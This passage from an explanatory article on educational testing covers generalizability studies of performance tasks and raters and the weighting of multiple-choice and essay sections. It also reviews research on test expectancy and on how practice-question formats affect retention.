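| Person | Some students do better overall | 0.298 | 29% |
| Task | Some tasks are harder for everyone | 0.092 | 9% |
| Rater | Some raters are stricter with everyone | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Person × task | Students differ in which tasks they do well on | 0.493 | 48% |
| Person × rater | Raters rank the students differently | 0.000 | 0% |
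| Task × rater | Raters differ in which tasks they mark strictly | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Remainder | Everything else | 0.148 | 14% |

The tester wants to measure only the variation in the first row. Nearly half of the variation comes from different students doing well on different tasks, and almost none comes from the raters.

If the purpose is to rank students who all take the same tasks, a hard task or a strict rater does no harm, because it affects everyone equally. The generalizability coefficient, which plays the role of reliability, is then

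V(*p*) / [V(*p*) + V(*pt*)/*n*ₜ + V(*pr*)/*n*ᵣ + V(rest)/(*n*ₜ*n*ᵣ)]

where V is a variance from the table, *p*, *t* and *r* stand for person, task and rater, and *n*ₜ and *n*ᵣ are the numbers of tasks and raters. Extra raters shrink only the terms divided by *n*ᵣ. The largest error term, V(*pt*), shrinks only with extra tasks.

| Tasks | Raters | Testing time | Scores to assign per student | Coefficient |
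|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 minutes | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 minutes | 3 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 75 minutes | 5 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3 | 75 minutes | 15 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1 | 150 minutes | 10 | 0.82 |

With five tasks, paying two more raters raises the coefficient by only 0.03. Ten tasks with one rater give a higher coefficient than five tasks with three, and they need a third less scoring. However, students spend twice as long taking the test.

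The same variances show why agreement between raters is a poor guide to the reliability of a test. When two raters score the same task on rocks, a student who is especially good with rocks gets high scores from both, so the person × task variance increases their agreement. Brennan's formula gives a correlation of about 0.84 between two raters scoring a single CAP task. But the score from that task has a coefficient of only 0.32 as a measure of how well the student does science in general, so a testing programme that reported only the 0.84 would seriously mislead parents.

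Brennan recalls studies published by Starch and Elliott in 1912 and 1913, in which teachers gave widely different grades to the same written work in English and geometry. The findings helped the case for objective tests. Today's testing programmes can get much better agreement between raters with detailed rubrics and careful training, but a student's performance still varies from task to task.

### Why more tasks help more than more raters

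In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) found results similar to California's in other school data and in two studies of military job performance. The military tasks included setting up a helicopter landing zone and reading the gauges in a ship's engine room, and retired non-commissioned officers rated the performances.

| Data | People tested | Person × task share of variance | Coefficient, one task and one rater | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
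|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| CAP science | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The rater effects were zero or negligible in all five. The exact numbers of tasks are less trustworthy because some samples were small. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the one-task coefficients reproduces the first four numbers to within one task, but gives about 29 instead of 35 for the riflemen.

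Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Reliability of Advanced Placement Examinations*, similarly found that differences between questions were a greater problem on AP exams than inconsistent raters. Longer tasks don't remove the problem. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, estimated that students might have to take as many as 9 to 17 long mathematics tasks for a reliable score. Each task lasts one to three hours, so even nine of the shortest would take more than a school day.

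If a 40-question multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.90, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.18 for one question, less than the 0.32 for one CAP task. But a student can answer a multiple-choice question in about a minute, so the 18 questions needed to reach 0.80 would take under 20 minutes. Shavelson and colleagues put the CAP test at two and a half hours.

Making the tasks more alike, so that a student who did well on one would do well on the others, could save time. This would raise reliability, but Brennan warns that it also narrows what the score means. Ten tasks about electric circuits could measure knowledge of circuits very consistently but be a poor measure of science. Results can also be inconsistent even across closely matched tasks on a single narrow topic. In one of the studies, children had to work out what was inside six mystery boxes by connecting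 batteries, bulbs and wires, and the same child could succeed with some boxes and fail with others.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the day of the test. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 students do two science tasks in May and again in October. The largest source of variation, at 59%, was the combination of person, task and occasion. For example, a student might do better on one task in May and on the other in October. Stable differences in which task each student did better on (person × task) accounted for 32%. Most testing programmes test each student only once, so they can't separate the two sources. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a 1999 re-analysis, concluded that both contribute to what had looked like a pure task effect. Grouping similar tasks and sampling from each group may therefore help less than testers had hoped.

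The amount of testing also depends on what the score is for. Shavelson and colleagues estimate that a state could rank schools with a coefficient of 0.80 by testing 100 students per school on five tasks each, because fluctuations in individual students' scores partly cancel in the school average. Decisions about an individual student require more tasks. With the CAP data and one rater, three tasks would place a student's score within about one point of their long-run average on a 0-to-4 scale, with 95% confidence. Narrowing that to half a point would take 12 tasks.

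### How many students would get a different grade?

A college can't tell from a reliability coefficient or a correlation how many students would be better or worse off without the written section. In *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Test Scores* (1996), Kennedy and Walstad asked how many students taking the AP economics exams would get the wrong grade if more multiple choice replaced the written part. In the version published in 1997, they argued that anyone thinking of dropping the written part should weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

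Counting wrong grades is harder than counting changed grades, because a student's grade can change through luck alone. Hickson, Reed and Sander (2010) point out in *To Use Constructed-Response Assessments, or Not to Use Constructed-Response Assessments?* that Kennedy and Walstad took the amount of error in the scores from outside analyses instead of estimating it from their own sample. If the assumed error is too large, real differences between the formats will look like chance.

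Hickson and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing the effect of changing the format with the variation students already accept from one test to the next. They had 7,754 records from introductory economics courses at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where instructors had written the constructed-response questions to test higher levels of understanding. They gave both formats the same distribution of grades, so that easier multiple-choice questions wouldn't raise everyone's mark. They then counted the students whose grades differed by a full letter or more, such as an A− and a B−.

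| Comparison | Students whose grade differed by a letter or more |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice and written answers, same term test | 32.9% |
| Multiple choice and written answers, same final exam | 22.7% |
| Written answers, term test and final exam | 33.3% |
| Multiple choice, term test and final exam | 25.1% |

Changing the format therefore moved about as many students as changing the test did. Hickson and colleagues conclude that switching to multiple choice would not reorder the class more than students are used to.

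The benchmark is useful, but the two kinds of change may have different consequences. Bad luck on one test tends to even out over a degree, but a student who is really better at explaining than at choosing answers would lose out on every test after the switch. Hickson and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate such lasting differences from chance. Students also cared about more than their rank. In a survey of a later class, only 3% thought an entirely multiple-choice test would be the fairest.

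### Combining the two scores

Most programmes that want written answers but don't have nine hours for them add a short written section to a longer multiple-choice one, then decide how much each should count. The AP Biology exam that Powers and Brennan studied had 100 multiple-choice points and 40 points for written answers. The exam's designers wanted multiple choice to supply 60% of a 150-point total, or 90 points, so they multiplied the multiple-choice score by 0.9 and the written score by 1.5. In World History, each section supplied half of the total.

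A section's influence on how students rank depends on more than its share of the points. If nearly everyone scores between 30 and 35 out of 50 on a section, it does little to separate students. Testers who want to control each section's influence therefore also have to check how widely its scores vary and how closely they track scores on the other section.

They could instead choose the weights that make the total as reliable as possible. Powers and Brennan found that this would raise the multiple-choice share on their two exams from 50–60% to 80–90%. A less reliable section adds more error per point, so it gets less weight. This makes sense if both sections measure the same ability, but otherwise the total reflects less of the ability that the written section was meant to measure.

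The table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical exam whose multiple-choice section has a reliability of 0.90 and whose essay section has a reliability of 0.60. Both sections are scaled to the same spread, and their true scores correlate at 0.77, as in AP English Literature. The last column gives the correlation between students' total scores and their true scores on the essays.

| Weight of multiple choice | Weight of essays | Reliability of the total | Correlation with true essay score |
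|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The most reliable total gives the essays about 15% of the weight. An equal split is less reliable but considerably better at identifying the students who write good essays. It is also better at this than the essays alone, because the multiple-choice score offsets some of the luck in a short essay section. The designers of the two AP exams seem to have accepted a similar tradeoff, since they gave written answers 40% to 50% of the points when reliability alone would have justified 10% to 20%.

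## Do students study differently for different test formats?

Students usually know the format of a test before they study for it. *How Test Expectancy Promotes Learning*, a blog post for teachers by Rivers, reports a survey in which students ranked test format third among the things that matter most for their grades, behind study time and the subject of the test. If students prepare differently for essays and multiple choice, the format affects how much they know going into the exam as well as how accurately the exam measures it. Psychologists call the effect of an expected format on study and memory "test expectancy."

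Students have long said that they prepare differently for different test formats. In a 1933 study by Terry, cited in *Test Expectancy and Memory for Important Information* (Middlebrooks, Murayama and Castel, 2017), students expecting multiple choice reported memorising separate details, while those who would have to write their answers reported looking for connections across chapters. A 1971 study by Hakstian casts some doubt on this. Psychologists turned to experiments because students' reports don't show whether preparing differently changes what they learn.

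### Two reasons for a better score

Suppose a researcher tells half of a class to expect an essay test and the other half to expect multiple choice. If each half then takes the test it expected, comparing their scores won't show whether they studied differently, because the essay test is probably harder. The standard experiment therefore gives some students in each half the format they did not expect, which makes four groups, shown here with invented average scores.

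| | Takes an essay test | Takes a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected an essay | A = 60% | B = 78% |
| Expected multiple choice | C = 50% | D = 76% |

The fair comparisons are within each column, between students who took the same test. If expecting an essay makes students learn more in general, A should beat C and B should beat D. If students benefit only from getting the format they prepared for, A should still beat C, but D should beat B. Both ideas predict the same result on the essay test, so researchers need the multiple-choice results to tell them apart.

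The two benefits can also occur together, and the four averages give the size of each:

general benefit of expecting an essay = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

benefit of a matching format = [(A − C) + (D − B)] / 2

In the example, the general benefit is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points and the matching benefit is (10 − 2)/2 = 4 points. Students who expected an essay get both benefits on the essay test, so they lead by 10 points. On the multiple-choice test, the mismatch reduces their 6-point lead by 4, leaving them 2 points ahead.

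Researchers can lead students to expect a format by announcing it or by giving several practice rounds in it. Rivers reports that learners adapt their strategies most when they have experienced the test. But Schmidt, in *Test Expectancy and Test Appropriate Processing in the Retention of Prose*, warned that people then learn strategies for those particular practice tests, which makes the results much less general. He therefore relied on instructions alone. With either method, a student can be surprised by the format only once, so the key comparison usually depends on a single test per person.

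### Meyer's result and the classroom

In 1934 Meyer published a study of what he called the old and new types of examination. Pupils who expected an essay did better on both essay and multiple-choice tests than pupils who expected multiple choice, according to *Test expectancy effect* (Arnould, 2017), an entry in a thesaurus of memory research. In the table above, A beat C and B beat D.

Later laboratory experiments often found the same pattern with recall tests, where people must produce the studied words, and recognition tests, where they pick them out from among others. These roughly correspond to constructed-response and selected-response tests. One explanation is that people expect recall to be harder and therefore study harder for it. This belief persisted in an experiment by Thiede, described by Middlebrooks and colleagues, in which the recognition test was actually harder than the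 recall test. Even after taking the tests, participants were more confident that they had learned the material when they expected recognition. Another explanation is that people who expect recall form more links between the items they study, though the evidence for that is mixed.

A 1991 meta-analysis by Lundeberg and Fox found that the advantage of expecting recall did not carry over to classrooms. Arnould summarizes the effect as appearing only in laboratory studies. Middlebrooks and colleagues, citing the same meta-analysis, add that whether students got the format they expected mattered more than which format it was, both in a number of classroom studies and in studies that used realistic materials, such as a multiple-choice exam on passages of text.

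This suggests that the materials matter more than whether the test is taken in a laboratory or a classroom. In a typical laboratory recognition test, people pick out the words they saw a few minutes earlier in a list of unrelated words, and a vague sense of familiarity is often enough to answer. In a good multiple-choice question about a textbook chapter, the options may all come from the chapter, so they will all seem familiar. A student who learned exact details for that question may have an advantage over one who prepared to write about the main argument.

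An experiment by Colak, described by Rivers, fits this explanation. College students read chapters of a psychology textbook and expected either a multiple-choice or an essay exam. Those who got the format they expected did better, immediately and two weeks later. This was a master's thesis, so the result should be treated cautiously, but textbook chapters are much closer to the material in a real course than a list of nouns is.

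Other studies with students or prose also found no advantage in expecting a recall test. Goldsmith (1985), in *Recall and recognition test expectancy effects*, found none among high or low achievers in grades 9 and 10. She could not tell whether the students had prepared the same way for both tests or had prepared differently without affecting their recall. McDaniel, Blischak and Challis (1994), in *The effects of test expectancy on processing and memory of prose*, gave readers three practice passages with essay or multiple-choice tests, while a comparison group expected a test of no particular kind. According to Rivers, expecting either format improved performance. Readers may therefore look for the important information in a text whenever they know the test format, which was one of the three hypotheses McDaniel and colleagues tested.

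### Learning what a test demands

The clearest evidence that learners adapt comes from experiments that Jason Finley and Aaron Benjamin published in 2012. They gave undergraduates lists of word pairs, such as *trumpet – planet*. After each list, some students took a cued-recall test, in which they saw "trumpet" and had to supply "planet". Others took a free-recall test, in which they recalled as many of the second words as they could, in any order and without cues. Each student took the same kind of test after four lists in a row, and so had four chances to learn what it required. After one more list, some students took the usual test and others took the other kind for the first time.

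The two tests reward different kinds of studying. Cued recall gives no credit for remembering "planet" without knowing which word it went with, while free recall gives no credit for the first word of each pair. As Rivers describes it, students noticed this, and those who had been taking cued-recall tests tended to link the words, for example by picturing a trumpet that blows out tiny planets. Those who had been taking free-recall tests concentrated on the second words, and some reported deliberately ignoring the first. Further tests of whether students recognised single words and pairings helped to reveal how their strategies had changed.

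On the last list, students who expected cued recall did better at cued recall than students who expected free recall, and the reverse was true for free recall. Finley (2010) first reported the experiments in his thesis, *Adaptive and qualitative changes in encoding strategy with experience*, where he points out that differences in effort could not produce this result, because a group that simply worked harder should have done better on both tests. In the other two experiments, the students also became better at judging their own learning and at dividing their study time to suit the format.

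It's less certain how much of the benefit came from the strategies students reported. Ahn and Chan, in *Does Testing Potentiate New Learning*, studied people learning Chinese–English word pairs and found that changes in reported strategies did not explain why tests between lists improved later learning. That is a different effect, but the finding is a reason not to treat students' descriptions of their methods as a full explanation.

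Finley and Benjamin showed that people can adapt to the demands of a test. But they compared cued recall with free recall, which are both constructed-response formats, so their experiments can't show whether a teacher should set essays or multiple choice.

People can also adapt to differences within the selected-response format. Garcia Marques and colleagues (2015) used only recognition tests, but some participants saw wrong options from the same categories as the studied words, while others saw wrong options from different categories. If a studied list includes several birds and the wrong options are all tools, remembering "birds" is enough to find the right answers, but it doesn't help if the wrong options are other birds. With practice, participants who saw same-category options stopped relying on categories. In a second study, such participants also did better on a surprise recall test.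 A multiple-choice test with plausible distractors may therefore encourage closer study than one with implausible ones.

### What students ignore when they expect recognition

Students can't learn everything in a course equally well, so it matters which parts they choose to learn. Middlebrooks and colleagues examined whether the test format students expect affects that choice. They showed 48 undergraduates eight lists of 20 words, at three seconds per word. Each word was worth between 1 and 10 points, and the students tried to earn as many points as possible on a test after each list.

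One group took a recall test after every list. The other group took a recognition test after each of the first four lists, picking the 20 studied words out of 40. On those lists, the recognition group picked 86% of the words correctly, while the recall group recalled 37%. After the fifth list, the recognition group got a surprise recall test and recalled 30% of the words, compared with 42% in the recall group. The gap on this last test was 0.70 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

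The groups also differed in which words they recalled. In the recall group, each additional point of value multiplied the odds of recalling a word by 1.37. In the recognition group, a word's value made no detectable difference. Ignoring the values was a sensible way to study for an easy recognition test, since students could recognise nearly everything anyway. But a teacher who saw only the score of 86% couldn't have known that the students hadn't prioritised the most important words, and the students may not have known either. *Test Expectancy Affects Metacomprehension Accuracy* (2011) concludes that tests influence what students think counts as learning.

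Middlebrooks and colleagues' experiment does not establish that expecting recall is better in general, because everyone took a recall test after the fifth list. Only the recognition group got a format it didn't expect, and nobody who expected recall got a recognition test instead. The recall group's lead could therefore come from a general benefit of expecting recall, from getting the expected format, or from some of each.

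After that test, everyone was free to prepare for recall, and the experimenters told them to do so for the last three lists. The recognition group soon recalled about as many words as the others, but still paid less attention to value. Each point multiplied their odds of recalling a word by 1.08, compared with 1.38 in the recall group. Over the nine points between the least and most valuable words, this makes the best words about 2 times as likely to be recalled, in terms of odds, in the recognition group and about 18 times in the recall group. (Middlebrooks and colleagues give 2.2 and 24.5, because they count ten steps instead of nine.)

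Some of that gap was due to practice, since the recall group had by then taken five recall tests. But the recognition group also paid less attention to value than the recall group had on its first three lists, when the recall group had no experience. Habits from the easier test seem to have persisted after the format changed.

In a second experiment, with 48 other students, Middlebrooks and colleagues made the recognition test harder. They showed the words one at a time and added two similar words for each studied word, so a student who had studied "shovel" also had to reject "shove" and "hovel". On the surprise test, students who expected recognition again recalled fewer words than those who expected recall (30% against 43%), but this time they recalled valuable words somewhat more often than less valuable ones. Once the researchers took experience with recall into account, the groups no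 longer differed significantly in their attention to value. They concluded that the harder recognition test had made it easier for students to adapt to recall.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. In the first experiment, on the first three recall tests that each group expected, each additional point of value multiplied the odds of recall by about 1.19 in the recall group and 1.08 in the recognition group. In the second, the figures were about 1.15 and 1.07. The gap was nearly the same size in both experiments but was statistically significant only in the first. The surprise test is better evidence that a demanding recognition test changes how people study.

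### From word lists to courses

Learners clearly adapt to the tests they expect, at least after some experience with them. In experiments with word lists, students who expect an essay often learn more, but in studies with realistic materials, students more often do better when the test matches the format they prepared for. The evidence therefore doesn't show that expecting an essay always improves learning. Courses also differ from word-list experiments because students have weeks to study instead of three seconds per word, and teachers may adjust their lessons to the exam.

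Even the benefit of expecting a test of any kind may be smaller in a course. In a laboratory experiment by Szpunar, McDermott and Roediger, students studied five word lists. Those who knew that a final test would cover all five did better on it, although they couldn't study the lists again. Haynie's *Effects of Anticipation of Tests on Delayed Retention Learning* found no such benefit among students in technology classes at North Carolina State University. They studied a 34-page booklet on new materials and took an unannounced 30-question multiple-choice test three weeks later. Those who had expected a graded test on the booklet, but never took it, averaged 13.9, and those who had expected no test averaged 13.5.

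Yet 31 of the 35 students who had expected the graded test said they wouldn't study material unless they expected a test on it. They may have overstated how much a test motivates them, or their extra studying may have had no effect that lasted three weeks. The comparison was also imperfect because the instructor had told the group without a test to study as if there would be one.

Rivers describes a study by Jensen and colleagues of two sections of a biology course that took different weekly quizzes. Students in one section had to recall basic facts, while students in the other had to explain concepts or apply them in new ways. On the final exam, the second section did better on the difficult questions. Rivers thinks these students had adjusted their studying to the level of question they expected. That is probably part of the explanation, but they may also have learned from answering such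 questions throughout the course.

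## Does practising on multiple-choice questions teach less than producing answers?

Students who answer questions about something they have read usually remember it better later than students who reread it. Psychologists call this the testing effect. It comes from answering the questions, not from any change in how people study when they expect a test. *Test format and corrective feedback modify the effect of testing on long-term retention* (Kang, McDermott and Roediger, 2007) cites an early demonstration, Spitzer's 1939 study of the whole sixth grade of 91 elementary schools in Iowa. Pupils who took a test soon after reading an article remembered more of it 63 days later than pupils who had not.

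Producing answers often teaches more than answering multiple-choice questions, but mainly when students get most of the answers right or see the correct ones afterwards. Well-written multiple-choice questions can teach almost as much, and for some purposes they teach more. They are also much quicker to mark.

Researchers in this field report gains in standard deviations. A gain of 0.5 means the average student who practised scored half a standard deviation above the comparison group's average, and so did better than about 69% of that group.

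### Why producing an answer might teach more

One explanation of the testing effect, retrieval effort, is that recalling a fact strengthens the memory of it, and harder recall strengthens it more. A short-answer question gives less help than a multiple-choice question, so it should teach more, whatever the format of the final test.

The other explanation, which psychologists call transfer-appropriate processing, is that practice works best when it uses the same mental processes as the final test. If this is right, multiple-choice practice should be best for a multiple-choice exam and short-answer practice for a short-answer exam.

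An experiment that Glover published in 1989 seemed to show that practice teaches more when it takes more effort. Four days after practising, people who had recalled a passage freely did best on every type of final test, followed by those who had recalled it with cues and then those who had only recognised sentences from it. But Kang and colleagues point out that the practice tests covered unequal amounts of the passage. The cued-recall test covered 12 of its 24 ideas and the recognition test only six.

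### What feedback changed

Kang and colleagues designed a fairer comparison. They had 48 undergraduates read four psychology articles of about 2,500 words each. After one article the students took a multiple-choice test on eight facts, and after another they took a short-answer test. After a third they read the eight facts as statements, and after the last they filled in an unrelated questionnaire. Three days later they took a final test on all four articles, half multiple-choice and half short-answer. In a second experiment, with 48 other students, a computer showed the correct answer after each practice question.

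The table gives the gain over the unrelated questionnaire, in standard deviations.

| Task after reading | Final multiple choice, no feedback | Final short answer, no feedback | Final multiple choice, with feedback | Final short answer, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Short-answer test | not significant | 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Reading the facts | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

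Without feedback, multiple-choice practice beat short-answer practice on both final tests. With feedback, short-answer practice produced larger gains on both, although its lead over multiple choice was statistically significant only on the final multiple-choice test. These results are evidence against the matching explanation, because neither experiment found that each format worked best for its own kind of final test.

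The practice scores explain much of the reversal. In the first experiment, students got 86% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 54% of the short-answer ones. A student who can't recall a fact and never sees the answer gets no further exposure to it. When students had missed a question in short-answer practice, they got it right on the final short-answer test only 6% of the time if they hadn't been shown the answer, and 27% of the time if they had. Multiple-choice practice left fewer errors to correct, and feedback made no significant difference to its overall benefit.

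Every student did the four tasks in the same order, with the multiple-choice test first and the questionnaire last, so tiredness may have distorted the comparisons within each experiment. Tiredness can't easily explain the reversal, since both experiments used the same order.

Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, found a similar pattern across many laboratory studies. His meta-analysis statistically pools 159 comparisons of taking practice tests with restudying for an equal time. The next table groups these comparisons by how many practice questions people got right.

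| Correct answers in practice | Average gain without feedback | Average gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 51–75% | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| More than 75% | 0.56 | 0.40 |

When people failed at least half the practice questions and got no feedback, they gained almost nothing over restudying. With feedback, the hardest practice tests gave the largest gains, as the effort explanation predicts. Rowland advises caution about the right-hand column because it rests on a limited set of studies.

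Feedback doesn't always give short-answer practice an advantage, however. In *Retrieval practice with short-answer, multiple-choice, and hybrid tests*, Smith and Karpicke (2014) ran four experiments in which a total of 372 people read short texts and practised in different formats. Everyone who practised saw the correct answers. In three of the experiments, short-answer practice had little or no advantage over multiple choice a week later. It had an advantage in the fourth, after Smith and Karpicke had raised the success rate in short-answer practice. They conclude that practice has to be successful as well as difficult, so seeing the right answer may not fully make up for failing to recall it.

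Smith and Karpicke also tried a hybrid format, in which students answer in their own words and then choose among options. A computer can still score the choice, which is the main practical advantage of multiple choice. In an earlier study by Park, sixth-graders who practised with a hybrid did better four days later than those who used ordinary multiple choice. In Smith and Karpicke's experiments, the hybrids, like short answers, clearly outperformed multiple choice only in the fourth experiment.

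### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Rowland (2014) found larger benefits from recall than from recognition. But Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan (2017), in *Rethinking the Use of Tests*, pooled 272 results from 118 articles and found a larger benefit from multiple choice than from short answers. The table gives the average gains by format of practice. Rowland's second column includes only studies that gave feedback or in which people got more than 75% of the practice questions right.

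| Practice format | Rowland, all studies | Rowland, feedback or high success | Adesope and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, including multiple choice | 0.29 | 0.36 | – |
| Multiple choice | – | – | 0.70 |
| Short answer | – | – | 0.48 |
| Cued recall | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Free recall | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Mixed formats | – | – | 0.80 |

Part of the conflict may come from differences in what the comparison groups did. Rowland accepted only studies in which the comparison group restudied the material for as long as the others practised. Adesope and colleagues also accepted studies in which the comparison group did something unrelated or nothing. Practice tests produced an average gain of 0.51 over restudying but 0.93 over unrelated activities or none, since a practice test gives students another look at the material that those last groups didn't get.

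This could produce a difference between formats where none exists. Suppose two formats teach equally well, but the studies of one all compare it with restudying, while the studies of the other are split evenly between the two comparisons. The averages would be 0.51 and 0.72 respectively. That difference of 0.21 is almost exactly what Adesope and colleagues found between short answers and multiple choice. Their averages by format don't separate the two comparisons, so it isn't clear how much of the gap they found arose this way.

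Rowland also used different categories, grouping multiple-choice questions under recognition with word-list tests that people can often pass on familiarity alone. His figure of 0.29 may therefore be too low for the quizzes teachers write.

Low success rates can also lower the average for recall. In Rowland's full set, free recall did no better than recognition, but its average rose from 0.29 to 0.81 when he kept only the studies with feedback or high success. Recognition rose only from 0.29 to 0.36. Adesope and colleagues didn't select studies this way when they compared formats, so their short-answer average may include studies in which students failed many questions and never saw the answers. Their similar overall averages with feedback (0.63) and without it (0.60) seem to count against this explanation, but they don't show that feedback taught nothing, because in most studies the comparison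 group saw the material again whenever the practice group got feedback.

Adesope and colleagues used a fixed-effects model, which treats all the studies as estimates of one true effect. Rowland used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary, and he argues that only this kind of model supports conclusions beyond the studies analysed. The 22 multiple-choice results varied far more than chance would produce, so the average of 0.70 is less certain than the fixed-effects calculation makes it look. Adesope and colleagues advise readers to interpret the multiple-choice result with caution, and teachers to choose a format that suits the material and the goal.

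In both meta-analyses, most of the studies averaged for one format differ from those averaged for another in much more than format, so the averages don't compare the formats directly. Experiments that give comparable students different formats are better evidence, and they suggest that short-answer practice teaches modestly more when students succeed during practice or get feedback.

### Quizzes in real courses

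Rowland left out studies of students learning material for their own classes. Adesope and colleagues included 30 classroom results, which showed an average gain of 0.67, close to the 0.62 for laboratory studies. In an older meta-analysis of 35 classroom studies, Bangert-Drowns and colleagues found a gain of only 0.23 from frequent testing. They compared frequently tested classes with classes that took few or no tests, so some of the comparison groups also got some of the benefit of testing.

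A few classroom studies have compared the formats directly. Kang and colleagues describe an online college course in which students took weekly quizzes with feedback and later sat multiple-choice exams. Students who had taken short-answer quizzes did better on the exams than those who had taken multiple-choice quizzes. In 1982, however, Duchastel and Nungester found that multiple-choice practice was better for a multiple-choice test two weeks later, in school classes that received no feedback. Their short-answer questions often needed only one word, and 29% of the students had discussed the passage with friends during those two weeks, which weakens the study as evidence for matching the practice format to the test.

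The meta-analyses also leave it unclear whether practice helps more when it has the same format as the final test. Adesope and colleagues found a somewhat larger gain when the formats matched (0.63 against 0.53). Rowland found a smaller gain when they matched (0.46 against 0.58), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Teachers may also find it hard to reproduce the feedback used in experiments. A computer can show the answer at once, while a class may wait days for a marked quiz. The delay may not be harmful. In Rowland's data, the average gain was higher with delayed feedback, although only six results used it. But participants in an experiment have to study the feedback. Adesope and colleagues cite a suggestion that students in a class may look at the percentage at the top of the page and ignore the rest.

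### How wrong options can help

Little and colleagues (2012) argued in *Multiple-Choice Tests Exonerated, at Least of Some Charges* that whether students search their memory on a multiple-choice question depends on the wrong options. Critics often assume that students skip this search because the answer is on the page. But if the wrong options are plausible, a student may have to recall why each one is wrong, and can learn something about all the options from one question.

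To test the idea, they wrote pairs of questions that shared a set of options but had different answers. One pair was about geysers in Yellowstone National Park:

- What is the tallest geyser in the park? (Steamboat Geyser)
- What is the oldest geyser in the park? (Castle Geyser)

The options for both questions were Old Faithful, Steamboat, Castle and Daisy. A student who had practised on the first question would not see the second until the final test. The student might reject Castle Geyser as the tallest by recalling that it is the oldest, which is the answer to the second question.

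In the first experiment, 32 undergraduates read passages about Yellowstone and Saturn, then practised answering questions on one of them without feedback. Half the students were given multiple-choice options. After playing Tetris for five minutes, all of them answered questions on both passages without options. Both kinds of practice helped on repeated questions, and multiple choice helped more. On related questions, students who had practised without options did worse than they did on the unpractised passage. Students who had practised with options did slightly better than they did on the unpractised passage, but the difference was not significant.

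The drop after practice without options fits a known side effect of recall, in which practising one answer can make a competing answer harder to remember. In other experiments, people who practised recalling "banana" from a list of fruits later found it harder to recall "orange" from the same list.

A second experiment with 96 students gave clearer results. Multiple-choice practice raised scores on related questions by 0.43 standard deviations, while practice without options gave no benefit. This held whether or not students got feedback. On repeated questions, students did about equally well after either format once they had seen the correct answers.

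Merely reading the names of the wrong options doesn't seem to be enough to help students recall facts about them later. In an earlier study by Little and Bjork, students had to say which outer planet astronomers discovered through mathematical predictions (Neptune). Practice improved later recall of facts about the wrong options when they were Uranus and Saturn, but not when they were Mercury and Mars, which students could reject at once because they are inner planets.

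These results matter for teachers because exams rarely repeat practice questions word for word. But the conditions were favourable. Students saw each question twice and had more than 20 seconds for each, and in the first experiment the experimenters encouraged them to use all of that time. A student hurrying through a quiz may just pick the option that seems most likely. The final test also came only five minutes after practice, although Little and Bjork later found that the benefits lasted 48 hours. Little and colleagues admit that good multiple-choice questions are hard to write, so an average classroom quiz may not teach as much.

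### When students remember the wrong answer

Plausible distractors also carry the risk that a student who chooses one will come to believe it. Roediger and Marsh warned in 2005 that learners can later give distractors as answers. Kang and colleagues measured how often students repeated their own mistakes three days later.

| Final test | Same wrong answer again, no feedback | Same wrong answer again, with feedback |
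|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65% | 30% |
| Short answer | 11% | 3% |

These are percentages of the questions that students had got wrong in multiple-choice practice. Since they got only about 14% wrong without feedback, the repeated errors made up roughly 9% of all the practised questions on the final multiple-choice test and 1.5% on the short-answer test. With feedback, the shares were about 4.5% and 0.5%. Practice still raised scores overall, but the errors would matter more on a harder quiz, where students choose more wrong answers.

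The quiz did not cause all of the repeated errors, because a student who misread the article might have made the same mistake twice without ever seeing the distractor during practice. These percentages therefore measure how often students repeated wrong answers, but not how many of those answers they learned from the quiz. In either case, showing students the correct answers is an easy remedy, and it cut the repetition by more than half on both final tests.

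### Beyond remembering facts

Most of this research measures whether people remember words or facts. Of the 272 results that Adesope and colleagues collected, 243 measured only retention and just 11 measured only transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a new situation. The average gain was 0.53 for transfer and 0.63 for retention, a difference that was not statistically significant. Eleven results are too few to show which practice format is better for transfer.

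In their first three experiments, Smith and Karpicke tested some inference as well as recall of facts. Some questions had answers that appeared word for word in the text, while others required students to combine facts from a paragraph. A week later, students who had practised in any format did better on both kinds of question than students who had only studied the text, and short answers again had little or no advantage over multiple choice. But practice had included inference questions with feedback, so students may partly have been remembering conclusions they had already seen. The fourth experiment, in which short answers did better, had no inference questions on its final test, so it can't show whether the advantage extends to reasoning.

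Even these inference questions have short, definite answers. None of the experiments described here required students to plan an essay, build an argument from sources or design an investigation, and Rowland's categories for final tests were free recall, cued recall and recognition. A history teacher can conclude that multiple-choice quizzes will help a class remember the causes of a war, especially if students go over the answers. These experiments did not test whether a term of such quizzes would help students write a better essay about those causes.

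## What do teachers change when test scores carry consequences?

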